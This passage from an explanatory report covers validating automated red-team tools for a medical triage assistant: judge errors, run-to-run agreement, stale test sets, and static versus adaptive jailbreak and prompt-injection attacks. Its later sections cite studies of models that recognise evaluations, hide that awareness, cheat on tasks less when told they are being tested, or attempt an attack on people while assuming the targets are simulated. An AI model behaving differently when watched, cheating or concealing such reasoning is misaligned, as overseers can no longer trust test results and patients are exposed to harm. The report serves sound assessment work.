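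Someone should also introduce faults on purpose and check whether the tool detects them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes developers doing this to their own system for checking software. They planted seven tests that could never fail, and the system accepted all seven. After they added a check for this fault, it accepted none of them. To test a red-team tool, a provider could disconnect the target, empty the prompt list or replace the judge with one that always answers "safe". If the tool still prints "PASS", its clean results are very weak evidence that the target is safe.

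The provider should repeat the validation after every update to the tool, the attacker model or the judge. The full exercise may be too expensive to run every week, but running the judge on a few dozen replies already known to be good or bad costs almost nothing.

### Comparisons on the same target

Validation has not made red-team tools interchangeable, since their results on the same system can differ widely. *OpenRT* (2026) tested many attack methods against the same models and found very large gaps in success rates. On DeepSeek-R1, for example, GPTFuzzer succeeded about nine times in ten, while RedQueen and CoA often succeeded less than one time in ten. A clean result from RedQueen or CoA would have been poor evidence that the model was safe.

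Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) compared four complete tools in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*. They ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval on the same four models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. garak had the widest range of attacks and the highest success rates, but in the worst case its judges were wrong about 37% of the successful attacks. PyRIT's judge was the most reliable. All four tools have changed since, so the ranking is out of date. Still, one tool may have better attacks and another a better judge, so the assessor can ask the provider to combine them or use both.

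### Tool qualification in aircraft and cars

Aircraft makers have dealt with unreliable test tools for decades. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a developer must qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a required process and nobody checks its output. A companion document, DO-330 (2011), sets out what qualification involves. The demands depend on what an undetected tool error could do and how critical the software is. They run from TQL-1, the strictest level, to TQL-5:

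| Use of the tool | Software whose failure could be catastrophic (level A) | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It checks the software, and the developer relies on it to omit or reduce other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It only checks the software | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

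At TQL-5, the user writes down what the tool must do in its working environment and shows that it does so. TQL-4 adds evidence about the tool's own requirements and development. Qualification covers one use on one project, so a certificate from another aircraft project is not enough.

The distinction between the lower two rows fits red teaming well. If clinicians review the triage assistant thoroughly and the automated run is an extra check, a tool error does limited damage. If the provider cites the clean result in category A to justify skipping the clinical review, the same error could let a dangerous assistant reach patients, so the assessor should demand much stronger validation.

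The car industry uses a similar scheme in ISO 26262-8. Engineers assess whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely they are to notice. If it could do either and they would probably not notice, the tool falls into the class that needs the most confidence. When a tool in this class is used for the most safety-critical functions, the standard recommends validating it or using one developed to a safety standard, rather than relying on a good record in past use. A red-team tool can miss errors, but a provider is more likely to notice them if people read a good sample of the unflagged replies, which would justify a less strict requirement.

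Both schemes work best when a tool stays the same after qualification. DO-178B, the 1992 version of the aviation standard, accepted only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. An attacker model or judge that samples its replies would not normally qualify, and a hosted model can also change from one day to the next. A provider can reduce the problem by running a fixed open model on its own computers. The tool would still lack the precise requirements that engineers write for an aircraft tool, because experts can disagree about whether a particular reply is unsafe.

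### Simulations in vehicle approval

Regulation (EU) 2018/858, on the approval of motor vehicles, allows manufacturers to replace some physical tests with computer simulations, but only for the technical rules it lists. The manufacturer must first validate the simulation by showing that its results are comparable to those of a physical test. The approval authority receives a validation report. If a later change to the model or software could invalidate that report, the manufacturer must tell the authority, which can require a new validation.

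The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles extend this approach to whole chains of simulation software. They require evidence about the simulation's data, its limits, its agreement with physical tests and the competence of the people who use it.

An automated red-team run could be treated as a simulation of real attackers and patients. The provider would then need an equivalent of the physical test, such as a week in which clinicians and security testers try to make the assistant fail. If they found five kinds of dosage error and the tool had found only one, the provider could hardly use the tool as a substitute for human testing. It would also be sensible to adapt the approval rule and require providers to tell the notified body whenever they change the judge or attacker model.

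The comparison would be much rougher than in a crash laboratory, where the same physical laws govern the simulation and the test, and engineers can measure the same force in both. Two teams of clinicians might find different faults in the same assistant, so the provider would be checking the tool against a standard that varies. Agreement on English conversations would also be weak evidence of agreement on Polish ones.

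### Testing of forensic tools

Police laboratories use software to copy disks and recover deleted files, and courts need to know whether it works. NIST has tested this software since around 2000 in its Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme. For each type of tool, NIST writes requirements and test cases and invites public comment on them. It then runs a specific version of a tool on data with known contents and publishes what the tool got right and wrong. NIST does not certify the tool, and each laboratory decides whether the errors matter for its work.

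In 2002 NIST reported that copies made with a version of dd, a standard Linux program for copying disks, lacked the last sector when the disk had an odd number of sectors (the small blocks in which a disk stores data). The error came from how the version of Linux in use read disks, not from dd. A laboratory that recorded only the version of dd would therefore have missed the source of the error. Similarly, a provider that records the release of garak but not the judge or the chat template would miss the source of an error that came from either of them.

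A public body could test red-team tools similarly, using a set of assistants with planted faults and publishing the misses and false alarms for each configuration. Providers would then not have to build their own sets. A disk copy can be checked bit for bit against the original, but a language model may contain faults that nobody planted, so a person would have to check whether an apparent false alarm is a real discovery. The results could also go out of date within weeks if the tool uses a hosted judge, whereas a 2002 version of dd still behaves as it did when NIST tested it. The provider should therefore pass replies with known answers through the judge at the start and end of every run and include the scores in the log.

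## Re-run the tests and judge whether the results agree

Suppose the notified body obtains the full configuration for category A and sends the same 520 dosage prompts to the triage assistant. The judge flags two replies, where the provider's run had none. The assessor has to decide whether the two runs disagree or differ only by chance.

Laboratories that test physical products have two terms for this kind of agreement. Repeatability is the agreement between results when the same people use the same method and equipment on the same thing within a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement between results from different people, equipment or laboratories. ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, expresses both by how widely results spread. To find the repeatability limit, a laboratory repeats a measurement and multiplies the standard deviation of the results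 by about 2.8. Two results under the same conditions should differ by more than this limit only about one time in 20. The limit for results from different laboratories is normally wider.

Neither term requires identical results, and a red-team run has more reasons to vary than a pressure test on a pipe.

### Why a second run differs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, which removes most of the variation. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, note that some models still vary even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent harmful requests to small open models five times each at that setting. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

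Re-running an adaptive attacker also produces different attacks. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) notes that attackers using PAIR, which revises a prompt after each reply, end up with a different "best attack" for each random seed. Success rates can vary widely between runs when the attacker is also being trained. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), three training runs of 36,864 attacks each had success rates of 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2%. The target was being trained too, so these figures do not show how much of the variation came from the attacker.

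Companies also reconfigure, update and withdraw the models that tools depend on. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the effect of a changed configuration can be hard to see in the overall score. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats four successive releases of one model as four separate judges. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) audited six papers on attacks against AI agents that operate a computer. For four of them, the main target had been retired and the researchers had not released their exact attack text. Saban also planned a direct comparison on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic retired the model first. The triage provider should therefore keep the tested version of the assistant running until the notified body decides, which may require its model supplier's agreement.

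### How much results vary from run to run

Larsen's full experiment used 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled the replies as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Within a single temperature, the figure was 5% to 12% at temperature zero and 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0.

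Part of this variation comes from the labels. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average across the models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Results were much less stable for requests for copyrighted text than for requests about self-harm, and Larsen suggests that models are least consistent where the boundary of harm is unclear. Results for borderline dosage advice might be similarly unstable. Larsen acknowledges that larger models may behave differently.

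Two runs can have similar totals even when they disagree on individual cases. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce 100 known security holes in the Linux kernel. They succeeded on 56 in the first run and 52 in the second, but 11 cases succeeded only in the first run and seven only in the second.

Automated attacks can vary more. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (*AMT-X*, 2026) ran the same attack tool three times, with 42 attacks per run, and 66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6% of the attacks fully succeeded. Chance could explain that spread in such small runs. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) tried a search-based red-team tool with five random seeds. One configuration averaged 4.6 findings per seed, but a single seed produced 16 of the 23 findings. The paper suggests that the average settles after three or four seeds, which is hard to establish with only five.

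*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs against a computer system with fixed weaknesses. Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke in on 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini on 56%, so a single run with GPT-4o-mini had a 44% chance of falling short. The testing software also failed to retry when Claude's servers were overloaded, which lowered Claude's completion rate. An assessor should check the log for such errors before treating a re-run that finds nothing as evidence that the system is secure.

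### Three checks, from cheap to expensive

| Check | What the assessor needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the stored transcripts again | The full log, the definition of a failure, and a second judge or a clinician | Missed failures, false alarms and vague criteria |
| Repeat the run with the same tool and settings | The full configuration, the tested version of the assistant, and working copies of the attacker model and judge | Lucky results, missing settings, changes to the assistant, and signs that the provider filed its best run |
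| Have another laboratory test the same claim with its own tool | Access to the assistant and any connected databases, and a precise statement of the claim | Faults that the provider's tool does not look for |

The notified body can ask for any of these as further evidence or tests. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute recommends light testing first to see whether deeper tests are worthwhile. Judging the transcripts again is the natural first step because it doesn't require querying the assistant.

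A judge usually gives similar scores when it scores the same replies again. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) scored identical replies three times and found very little variation for most models. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, one judge scored 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for its average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but that was about as large as the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. In Larsen's test, however, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests at temperature zero, and the judge labelled those replies inconsistently for nine of the requests.

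Different judges disagree far more. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges on 596 human-labelled replies. Three general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65% of the real failures. A specially trained classifier caught 97%, but raised more false alarms than most of the general-purpose models. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking of attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translation into rarely used languages was the most successful of eight attacks according to two judges and the least successful according to a third.

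Judges may agree more on comparisons than on absolute rates. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, had four judges score the same stored replies. They disagreed about the success rates, partly because only some counted a reply as a success if it gave the structure of an attack without its harmful content. All four agreed on which version of the attack worked better. The triage report makes no such comparison, so its 0% depends heavily on one judge. If a second judge flagged 15 of the stored dosage replies, a clinician could read all 15 in an hour.

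Repeating the run tests more, because the assistant has to answer again. The assessor can resend the same prompts if the tool uses a fixed list, but new random seeds are more informative for an adaptive tool, since the old ones would at best repeat the same attacks. In both cases, a second run can still miss faults that the tool doesn't test for. If none of the 52 families concerns doses for children, for example, repeating the run will not reveal a fault there.

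Another laboratory might measure attack success differently. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should be able to define their own measures instead of only validating the company's choices. But the two attack success rates may then estimate different things, which Chouldechova and colleagues consider enough to make a comparison meaningless. The laboratories should therefore use the same definition of failure and test the same claim, for example that fewer than 1% of a patient's attempts produce a dose that a pharmacist would call dangerous. The International Network likewise recommends scoring replies the same way in every comparison, even where evaluators have reason to vary the prompts.

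### When a failure does not come back

Suppose a clinician reads the category A log and finds a dangerous dose that the judge missed. The provider sends the same prompt ten more times, gets ten safe replies and asks the assessor to disregard the failure.

If the assistant gives the dangerous dose in 20% of its replies to that prompt, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten retries is

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 89%

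In the other 11% of cases, all ten retries would look safe even though the fault affects one reply in five. Rarer faults are much easier to miss:

| Share of replies with the fault | Chance of at least one failure in ten retries | Retries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that the replies are independent, the settings stay the same and the scorer catches every failure. If the triage judge scores the retries and misses one failure in five, the 89% falls to 83%.

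After ten safe retries, the 95% upper bound on the fault's rate for that prompt is 26%. The retries help show how common the fault is, but the log already proves that it happened. To have the failure removed from the record, the provider would need different evidence, such as proof that the tool had been connected to the wrong version of the assistant.

### When two runs give different counts

The provider found no failures in 520 replies, and the assessor found two in a run of the same size. If the true failure rate was the same in both runs, each failure was equally likely to turn up in either, so the chance that both turned up in the assessor's run is ½ × ½, or one in four. If there had been five failures, the chance that all of them turned up in the assessor's run would be one in 32, or about 3%.

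| Failures in the assessor's run, with none in the provider's | Chance of such a split if the rates are equal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 3% |

This is a one-sided Fisher's exact test. Given the total number of failures, it calculates the probability that chance would put at least as many in the assessor's run as were observed. It is one-sided because the assessor is concerned that the provider's result was too good. At the usual 5% cut-off, four failures in the assessor's run are compatible with the provider's clean run, but five are not.

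The statistical test assumes that failures occur independently. If both runs use the same 520 prompts, grouping the prompts into families matters little, because both runs contain the same families. But if the assessor writes new prompts in families of ten, all five failures could come from one family that happens to exploit a weakness, and they would then be little more evidence than a single failure. A temporary fault at the hosting company could also spoil several replies at once.

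Two failures are therefore no reason to suspect the provider of hiding anything, but they could still be enough to refuse the certificate if a clinician confirms them. If all 1,040 replies are treated as independent, the upper bound on the rate of flagged replies is 0.60%, only slightly above the 0.57% from the clean run alone.

Five failures suggest a real difference but don't show its cause. The assistant or the judge may have changed, or the provider may have left out a setting or filed the best of several runs. Scoring both sets of transcripts with the same judge would show whether a change in the judge caused the difference.

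The test can also miss a real difference. If the assistant now failed on 1% of prompts, a run of 520 would produce five or more failures only about 60% of the time.

### The joint testing exercises

The closest thing to an inter-laboratory comparison comes from the International Network, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes. In its first exercise, teams from the US, the UK and Singapore tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

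All three teams gave the model eight worked examples for a set of school mathematics problems, but Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to different limits on reply length and different ways of extracting the answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, the teams wrote different prompts to see how much that mattered, and scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%.

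The network concluded that small differences in method can have a large effect, and discussed registering experiments in advance. It described the corrected mathematics results as aligned, but the UK and US scores differed by 1.6 percentage points, and their stated margins of 0.6 and 0.5 did not overlap. The published account does not give a limit on how far scores can differ and still count as agreeing.

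The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, in 2025, covered AI agents and had two parts. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests, while other members translated the tasks and labelled the results (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). This part compared judges more than laboratories. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two model judges disagreed with the human labels about 23% and 28% of the time, and the participants concluded that such judges cannot yet reliably replace people. The human labellers also sometimes disagreed with one another.

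For the cybersecurity part, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran two benchmarks with common settings. Each team then varied a different setting, such as the temperature, the available tools or the maximum length of an attempt. Most changes had little effect, but a higher temperature reduced the success rate of one model, which the report labels Model E in the analysis and Model F in the conclusions. On one benchmark, two models made ten attempts at each of 79 tasks. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 tasks, and the other did so in 39. Uncertainty about the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

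None of the three exercises compared complete red-team tools on the same target, as a proficiency test would. In the first, however, the test software caused a gap of several percentage points, which disappeared once the teams read one another's logs. If an assessor re-runs the tests in the triage report and gets different results from the provider's, the assessor should therefore compare the logs before attributing the difference to the assistant.

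### Agreement bands

A notified body could avoid arguing over what counts as agreement by setting a band before the re-run. For category A, the calculation above gives a band of zero to four flagged replies. For category B, the provider's run had 26 flags in 520 replies. If the replies are independent, the standard deviation of that count is

√(520 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 5

Multiplying the standard deviation by 2.8, as in ISO 5725, gives 14 flags. A re-run would agree with the first run if it had 12 to 40 flags, or 2.3% to 7.7%.

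That formula is too optimistic for an adaptive tool, whose results may vary much more than independent replies would. The provider should run such a tool several times with different seeds and calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the next run's result should fall. Blackwell and colleagues do the same for benchmark scores. The assessor should also check which attacks succeeded, since two runs with the same total can contain different failures.

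A reasonable objection is that wide bands excuse poor tests, since an erratic tool produces a wide band and almost any later result then agrees with it. For the search-based tool described earlier, five seeds had a mean of 4.6 findings and a standard deviation of 6.0, so the standard formula gives a band of zero to about 23. A re-run could find nothing, or more than four times the mean, and still count as a successful replication.

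The notified body can answer much of this objection by also limiting the width of the band. If the test plan for category B allowed at most 4% of replies to be flagged, a band of 2.3% to 7.7% would be too wide to separate a pass from a fail. With 5,200 independent prompts and the same 5% result, the band would shrink to about 4.2% to 5.8%, which is entirely above the limit. A provider whose tool produces too wide a band would have to run more tests or find a better tool.

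Even a narrow band shows only that the tool is consistent. A judge that misses every overdose in the first run will miss them again in the second, so the positive controls have to come first.

There is no agreed width for these bands yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presents it as a way to make results more reproducible and comparable. For now, the provider and the notified body would have to agree on a band themselves before either sees the second result.

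## Check whether the tests are stale or recognisable

Two runs can agree closely and both be misleading. The 520 dosage prompts may have been a good test of the triage assistant when the provider chose them but a poor one now, because the assistant has learned them or attackers use different methods. The assistant may also recognise the prompts as a test and answer more carefully than it would for a patient. Re-running the same prompts reproduces both faults, so the assessor has to look for them in other ways.

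### Four ways a test set goes stale

A stale test set no longer measures what it once did. Each common cause leaves its own sign:

| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| The target learned the tests in training | It handles the published wording but fails when somebody rewords the same request |
| The provider tuned its defences to the tests | It handles the old attack families but fails on new families that use methods already known at the time |
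| Attackers found new methods | An unchanged copy of the target still passes the old tests but fails on attacks published since |
| The target or its use changed | The old prompts give different results on the new version, or patients' questions no longer resemble the prompts |

Developers train language models on text from the web, so a public list of attack prompts can end up in the training data by accident, which is called contamination. To measure contamination in school mathematics, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote more than a thousand new problems to match a popular public set, as described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, but many of the leading models showed little or no drop, so an assessor should check for contamination instead of assuming it.

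Safety tests may be easier to learn than mathematics tests, because the right answer is often the same refusal. Kaur distinguishes between refusing particular wordings and avoiding the harm itself. A clean benchmark result is evidence that a model avoids the harm only to the extent that the result holds for reworded prompts and unfamiliar attacks, and Kaur's reporting template has a field for each. A clinician could reword 50 of the 520 prompts without changing the medical facts, and the assessor could send both versions to the triage assistant.

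Even without contamination, a provider can tune a product to the tests by running the tool, adding a filter for whatever failed, and repeating this until nothing fails. Article 9 of the AI Act encourages such repairs, and a provider may also deliberately train the product on known attacks, which makes it safer against them. But the final run shows only that the repairs work on the prompts that led to them. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study in which simple baselines sometimes matched or beat the leading jailbreak detectors on unfamiliar data, which suggests that developers had fitted those detectors to familiar attacks. If the provider's records show 14 runs of the same 520 prompts before one with no failures, the assessor should treat those prompts as development data.

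When many developers work against the same public prompts, nearly every system eventually passes them. Kaur describes this saturation as a structural consequence of making test sets public. An unsafe system is then almost as likely as a safe one to produce a clean result, so the result's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

Srivastava and colleagues cite attack success rates for recent defences that are near zero in static tests but above 90% with adaptive attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reports matching results for 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. The developers had typically tested on fixed lists of attacks or with weak automated attacks not designed for the defence in question. Adaptive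 attackers with considerable resources succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and none of the defences proved robust.

Later work found smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that rarely fell to static attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones. The paper attributes this partly to training examples that leave out whole attack strategies.

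Static tests can also lead a provider to pick the weaker defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods, ACT and BCT, for resisting injected instructions. On the model GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better in static tests, but an attacker trained against each defended model succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

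Some static results hold up against adaptive attackers. The defence in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) stopped 94% of injected instructions in a static test and did only modestly worse against adaptive attackers. The most elaborate attacks succeeded in none of 30 scenarios, although with so few scenarios the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. None of 12 attempts to make the system authorise an action succeeded, and the paper also proves mathematically that untrusted text cannot grant that authority. An assessor should therefore ask whether a provider's static result depends on a fixed rule of this kind or on what the model has learned to refuse.

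For the triage assistant, adaptive attacks matter more in category B than in category A, where most of the people at risk are ordinary patients.

### What 120 new prompts can show

Suppose the notified body uses its power to run further tests. It writes 120 dosage prompts the provider has never seen and sends them to the same version of the assistant. The provider's judge scores the replies, and a clinician confirms six failures.

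| Prompts | Replies | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's old prompts | 520 | 0 | 0% |
| Assessor's new prompts | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Both sets pooled | 640 | 6 | 0.9% |

The pooled rate is calculated correctly but summarises the results poorly. If the test plan had set a limit of 1%, the assistant would pass on the pooled rate but fail by a wide margin on the new prompts. The provider could also lower the pooled rate as far as it liked by adding old prompts. With 5,200 old prompts instead of 520, the rate would be 0.1%, although the assistant would be no safer. The report should therefore give the two rates separately.

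The difference is unlikely to be due to chance if the replies were independent. If both sets had the same failure rate, all six failures would then fall among the new prompts only about once in 25,000 times. But if the 120 new prompts are 12 families of ten and a single family produced all six failures, the comparison is between 12 new families and 52 old ones. The chance that the one failing family is new is then 12 in 64, or 19%. The assessor should therefore spread the new prompts over as many families as possible.

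A real difference doesn't prove that the old prompts are stale, because the new ones may be harder. To check, the assessor could send both sets to a comparable model released before either set existed. If that model fails about equally often on both, the sets are similarly difficult, and the triage assistant has probably learned the old prompts or the provider has tuned it to them. If the older model also fails much more often on the new set, difficulty explains at least part of the gap.

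The old set may also have been weak from the start. In the worst case, the 520 prompts amount to only 52 independent trials, and an assistant that failed on 5% of families would pass all 52 about 7% of the time. Whatever the explanation, the 5% failure rate is the better guide to how the assistant handles unfamiliar dosage questions.

The 120 prompts are new only once. After the provider has seen the six failures and repaired them, the next check needs other prompts.

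### Volkswagen's defeat device

A test can be new and still give a false result if the product recognises it. The best-known precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and a driver followed a published sequence of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in a September 2015 notice of violation that the engine software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the official test, the software ran the emission controls in full. On the road it made them less effective, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to 10 to 40 times the permitted level.

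Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014, using portable equipment to measure exhaust as the cars drove on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met it on laboratory rollers. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the equipment was not the problem. Volkswagen first offered a recall to update the software. It admitted the deception only after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

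Repeating the laboratory test would have produced more clean results. The researchers exposed the fault by measuring the same cars in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test. The EU added road tests to vehicle approval in 2017. At first it allowed new models to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road.

### Language models that recognise a test

A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do so. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) showed that simple classifiers could use the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B to separate test prompts from real use. The classifiers also identified current safety tests as tests, which suggests that the model already represents those prompts as artificial.

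Newer models often themselves raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-deployment test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

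A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own figure for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's reviewing models linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the audited model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect on behaviour.

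The direction of the effect seems to vary. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's correct purpose shifted their scores substantially in one direction, and telling them an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

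*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment using a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work, which took a couple of days, as very tentative, but an assessor cannot assume that an effect measured on one model applies to another.

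If a model can recognise a test, sending more prompts can't always make a clean result stronger evidence of safety. Kaur argues this for a model that adopts a single way of behaving once it infers that it is in a test. Suppose an unsafe triage assistant recognises the whole run as a test 90% of the time and then gives only safe answers. It will produce a clean result at least 90% of the time, whether the tool sends 520 prompts or 52,000. A clean result is therefore at least 0.9 times as likely from this unsafe assistant as from a safe one, so an assessor who started at a 50% chance that the assistant was unsafe can lower that estimate only to about 47%.

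A provider might use recognition to excuse failures, for example by arguing that the assistant gave six dangerous doses because it thought no real patient was involved. AISI's researchers considered a similar excuse after Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during a test in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The triage assistant's failure rate might differ with real patients, but the test has shown that it can give dangerous doses.

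Searching the transcripts for remarks about testing will miss most cases where the model recognises a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness.

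In a paired test, the assessor asks each medical question twice, once in the tool's wording and once in an ordinary conversation with spelling mistakes, irrelevant details and a plausible medical history. This is the nearest equivalent of measuring the same car in the laboratory and on the road. If the failure rates differ, the realistic version deserves more weight. Conversations from a limited release would be better still, if the patients agree and the provider removes their names. The provider should also remove obvious clues from the test system, such as a patient record in the name of "Test Patient 1".

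### Ways to keep tests fresh

| Remedy | Mainly protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test set | Training on the tests | Outsiders cannot check the prompts |
| Rotation | Tuning to old tests and new attack methods | Results from different rounds are hard to compare |
| Sample chosen by the assessor | Tuning to a known list | Two providers may face tests of different difficulty |
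| Fixed expiry date | Ageing that nobody notices | The date is arbitrary |
| Retest after changes | Changes in the target | Nothing triggers a test when only the attacks change |

Kaur recommends secret test sets that independent bodies keep under controlled access. But the provider or its model supplier normally controls the servers the assistant runs on, and so receives every prompt. The notified body can forbid them by contract to keep the prompts or train on them, but it may have trouble detecting a breach. If the notified body refuses a certificate, it must also give detailed reasons, which will usually mean revealing some of the failures. A secret set can therefore be used for only a limited number of assessments.

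Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding bad prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many prompts in a jailbreak evaluation were harmless, which they could do only because the prompts were published. A secret set with the same defect could cause good products to fail unfairly for years. The keeper of the set could let clinicians inspect it in confidence and publish each prompt after retiring it, so that the public could eventually check it too.

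Rotation replaces part of the set before each round. If the notified body swaps 30 of its 120 prompts every quarter, no prompt stays in use for more than a year. A higher failure rate could then mean that the assistant has become worse or that the new prompts are harder. Examination boards distinguish between these explanations by repeating some questions from one year to the next, and the 90 prompts that stay could serve the same purpose. However, the provider has also had the most time to learn those prompts.

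The notified body could instead keep a pool of 2,000 varied prompts and draw 120 at random after the provider has frozen the version for assessment. Even if the provider knows the whole pool, tuning the assistant to it would probably help patients more than tuning it to 52 families. Checking the pool would be expensive, because at five minutes a prompt a clinician would need about 167 hours. Automated generation reduces the cost of writing prompts, and Srivastava and colleagues cite a test generator that found substantially more unsafe behaviour than static suites. Someone still has to check that the prompts make medical sense.

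An expiry date is the easiest remedy to enforce. Under Article 44 of the AI Act, a certificate can last up to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for systems in Annex III. Red-team evidence can become outdated much sooner, as the 12 defences show, so it needs a shorter validity period than the certificate it supports. The exact period is a matter of judgement, and the payment-card industry's quarterly scans are only a rough guide. A provider that replaces its model before the expiry date, even a week after the test, should retest then. Srivastava and colleagues regard red teaming as a cycle to repeat, especially after a structural change to the application.

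### Substantial modification

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, even if the system stays with its current user. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the initial assessment and technical documentation covered them.

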